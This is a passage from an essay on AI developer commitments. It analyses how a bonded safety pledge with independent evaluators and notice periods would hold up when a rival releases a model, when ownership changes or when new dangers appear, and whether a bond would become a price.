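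Next, a rival releases a powerful model without comparable safeguards. A wants to release its own model, which has failed the test. Under many existing frameworks, A's executives could decide that the rival had changed the situation and go ahead, but under this pledge they need four evaluators to agree and must wait 90 days. A can expect to lose about $2.05 billion more by breaking the pledge than by keeping it, so it waits if an immediate release is worth less than that.

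But the rival's move could raise the value of a release to $3 billion, because A might lose its customers permanently. A would then do better by forfeiting the bond. The drafters could let the pledge relax automatically if the panel confirmed that a rival had released a similar model, but then the least careful company would set the standard for everyone. An assurance contract that also bound the rival would be a better solution. A more modest one is Anthropic's procedure, which requires both its board and its trust to explicitly approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the existing risk.

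The pledge works best when researchers discover a new danger. They find that a model already on sale can guide a novice through a step in making a pathogen, and the tests don't cover that step. Three evaluators halt the release that afternoon, and A takes the model offline to avoid losing its bond. The panel has 14 days to write a stricter test, which it can adopt without A's consent.

The result would be different if the model had instead learned to break into hospital computers. The panel could halt the release for 14 days, but A could then put the model back online because the promise covers only biology. Letting the panel add new dangers to the promise would fix this, but A would then be risking $2.2 billion on terms it had never seen, which few boards would accept. Neither version would help if A had published the model's weights.

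Finally, a new owner takes control of A. A leading developer could realistically change ownership, and Anthropic began presenting its shares to public investors on November 10, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. The new owner cannot withdraw the bond, dismiss the panel or shorten the delay. Based on the earlier figures, an unjustified proposal to loosen the pledge would have a 3 percent chance of winning four votes. But if the owner made ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 27 percent. The pledge should therefore allow only one proposal to loosen it every six months.

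The owner could also move the weights to another of its companies, unless the pledge required any recipient to post its own bond. It could simply wait until the two years are over. If it valued an early release at $10 billion, it could forfeit its bond instead of waiting.

### Would developers sign?

A developer acting alone would probably refuse this pledge. At 4 percent, locking up $2.2 billion costs $88 million a year, and the chance of a false record adds an expected loss of about $19 million. The developer would also be giving outsiders power over its most valuable product. Refusal is less likely if competitors sign at the same time, or if a government, an insurer or a large customer makes a pledge a condition of doing business.

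A developer could start with the 90-day notice for loosening and leave out the bond and the blockchain. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to publish version 3.0 of its policy by November 26, 2025, instead of February 24, 2026. It might still have dropped its pause pledge, but its employees, its customers and lawmakers would have had three months to argue about it first. A notice period would also be an easy first step toward formalizing the company's voluntary measures, as Amodei hopes to do. If a company refused even that, the public would have some reason to doubt how firmly it meant its other promises.

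### Would they promise only what is easy to measure?

A developer that risks billions of dollars will want unambiguous terms, but the most serious dangers are hard to define that way. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong reward for one measurable task can draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. A developer whose bond depends on biology test scores might move researchers to biology from work on deception, which no test in the contract covers.

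Numbers don't remove the need for judgment either. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires the pace of AI progress to double. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said that Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. If $2.2 billion had depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, both sides would have had a reason to fight over every assumption, even though we can learn almost nothing about the danger from such a small difference.

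Strict terms are better used to protect the evaluators who judge a model's danger. It is usually fairly clear whether they received the model 30 days before its release, kept their access and had 90 days' notice of any loosening of the pledge. A bond could depend on these facts, while the evaluators reached their own conclusions about danger and published as much as they could. This would make it harder for a developer to prevent a warning, though it would not force the developer to act on one.

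### Would the bond become a price?

People may also come to regard a penalty as the price of breaking a rule. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports evidence of this from ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents about doubled at those centers and did not rise at the four without a fine.

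*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, gives the usual explanation, that the fine turned extra care into a commodity. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now felt that they were paying for her time. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that it was nothing worse than 10 shekels.

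Both explanations could apply to an AI developer. A company that breaks a pledge today risks public anger, resignations and new laws, and it cannot be sure how bad these will be. If it forfeited a bond, its executives could say the company had paid the agreed amount.

The study is limited evidence about bonds. It tested one small fine, so it doesn't show that a large one would also fail. It also recorded only weekly averages for each center, so Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, designed a follow-up with more detailed data. A French city got a different result when it began fining late parents at its municipal day-care centers. It had consulted parents beforehand and emphasized the trouble lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort.

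The French example suggests that the size of a bond should depend on what the developer stands to gain from a breach. A bond larger than that gain will deter even a company that sees it purely as a price. The agreement should also state that forfeiting the bond does not give the developer permission to continue, and should leave courts and regulators free to act.

The timing of the penalty also matters, because a developer that loses the whole bond on the first day has no further financial reason to withdraw the model. If the contract instead took $50 million a day, a developer earning $20 million a day from the model would have a reason to stop. But it might decide that a one-week head start was worth $350 million. Taking half the bond immediately and the rest in daily installments would make both a short breach and a long one expensive.

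The Haifa centers dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had while it was in place. They had learned to think of lateness as something they could buy, and removing the fine did not restore their sense of obligation. A bond that expires after two years could similarly leave a developer less committed to safety than before it signed, so the drafters should decide what will replace the bond before anyone deposits the money.
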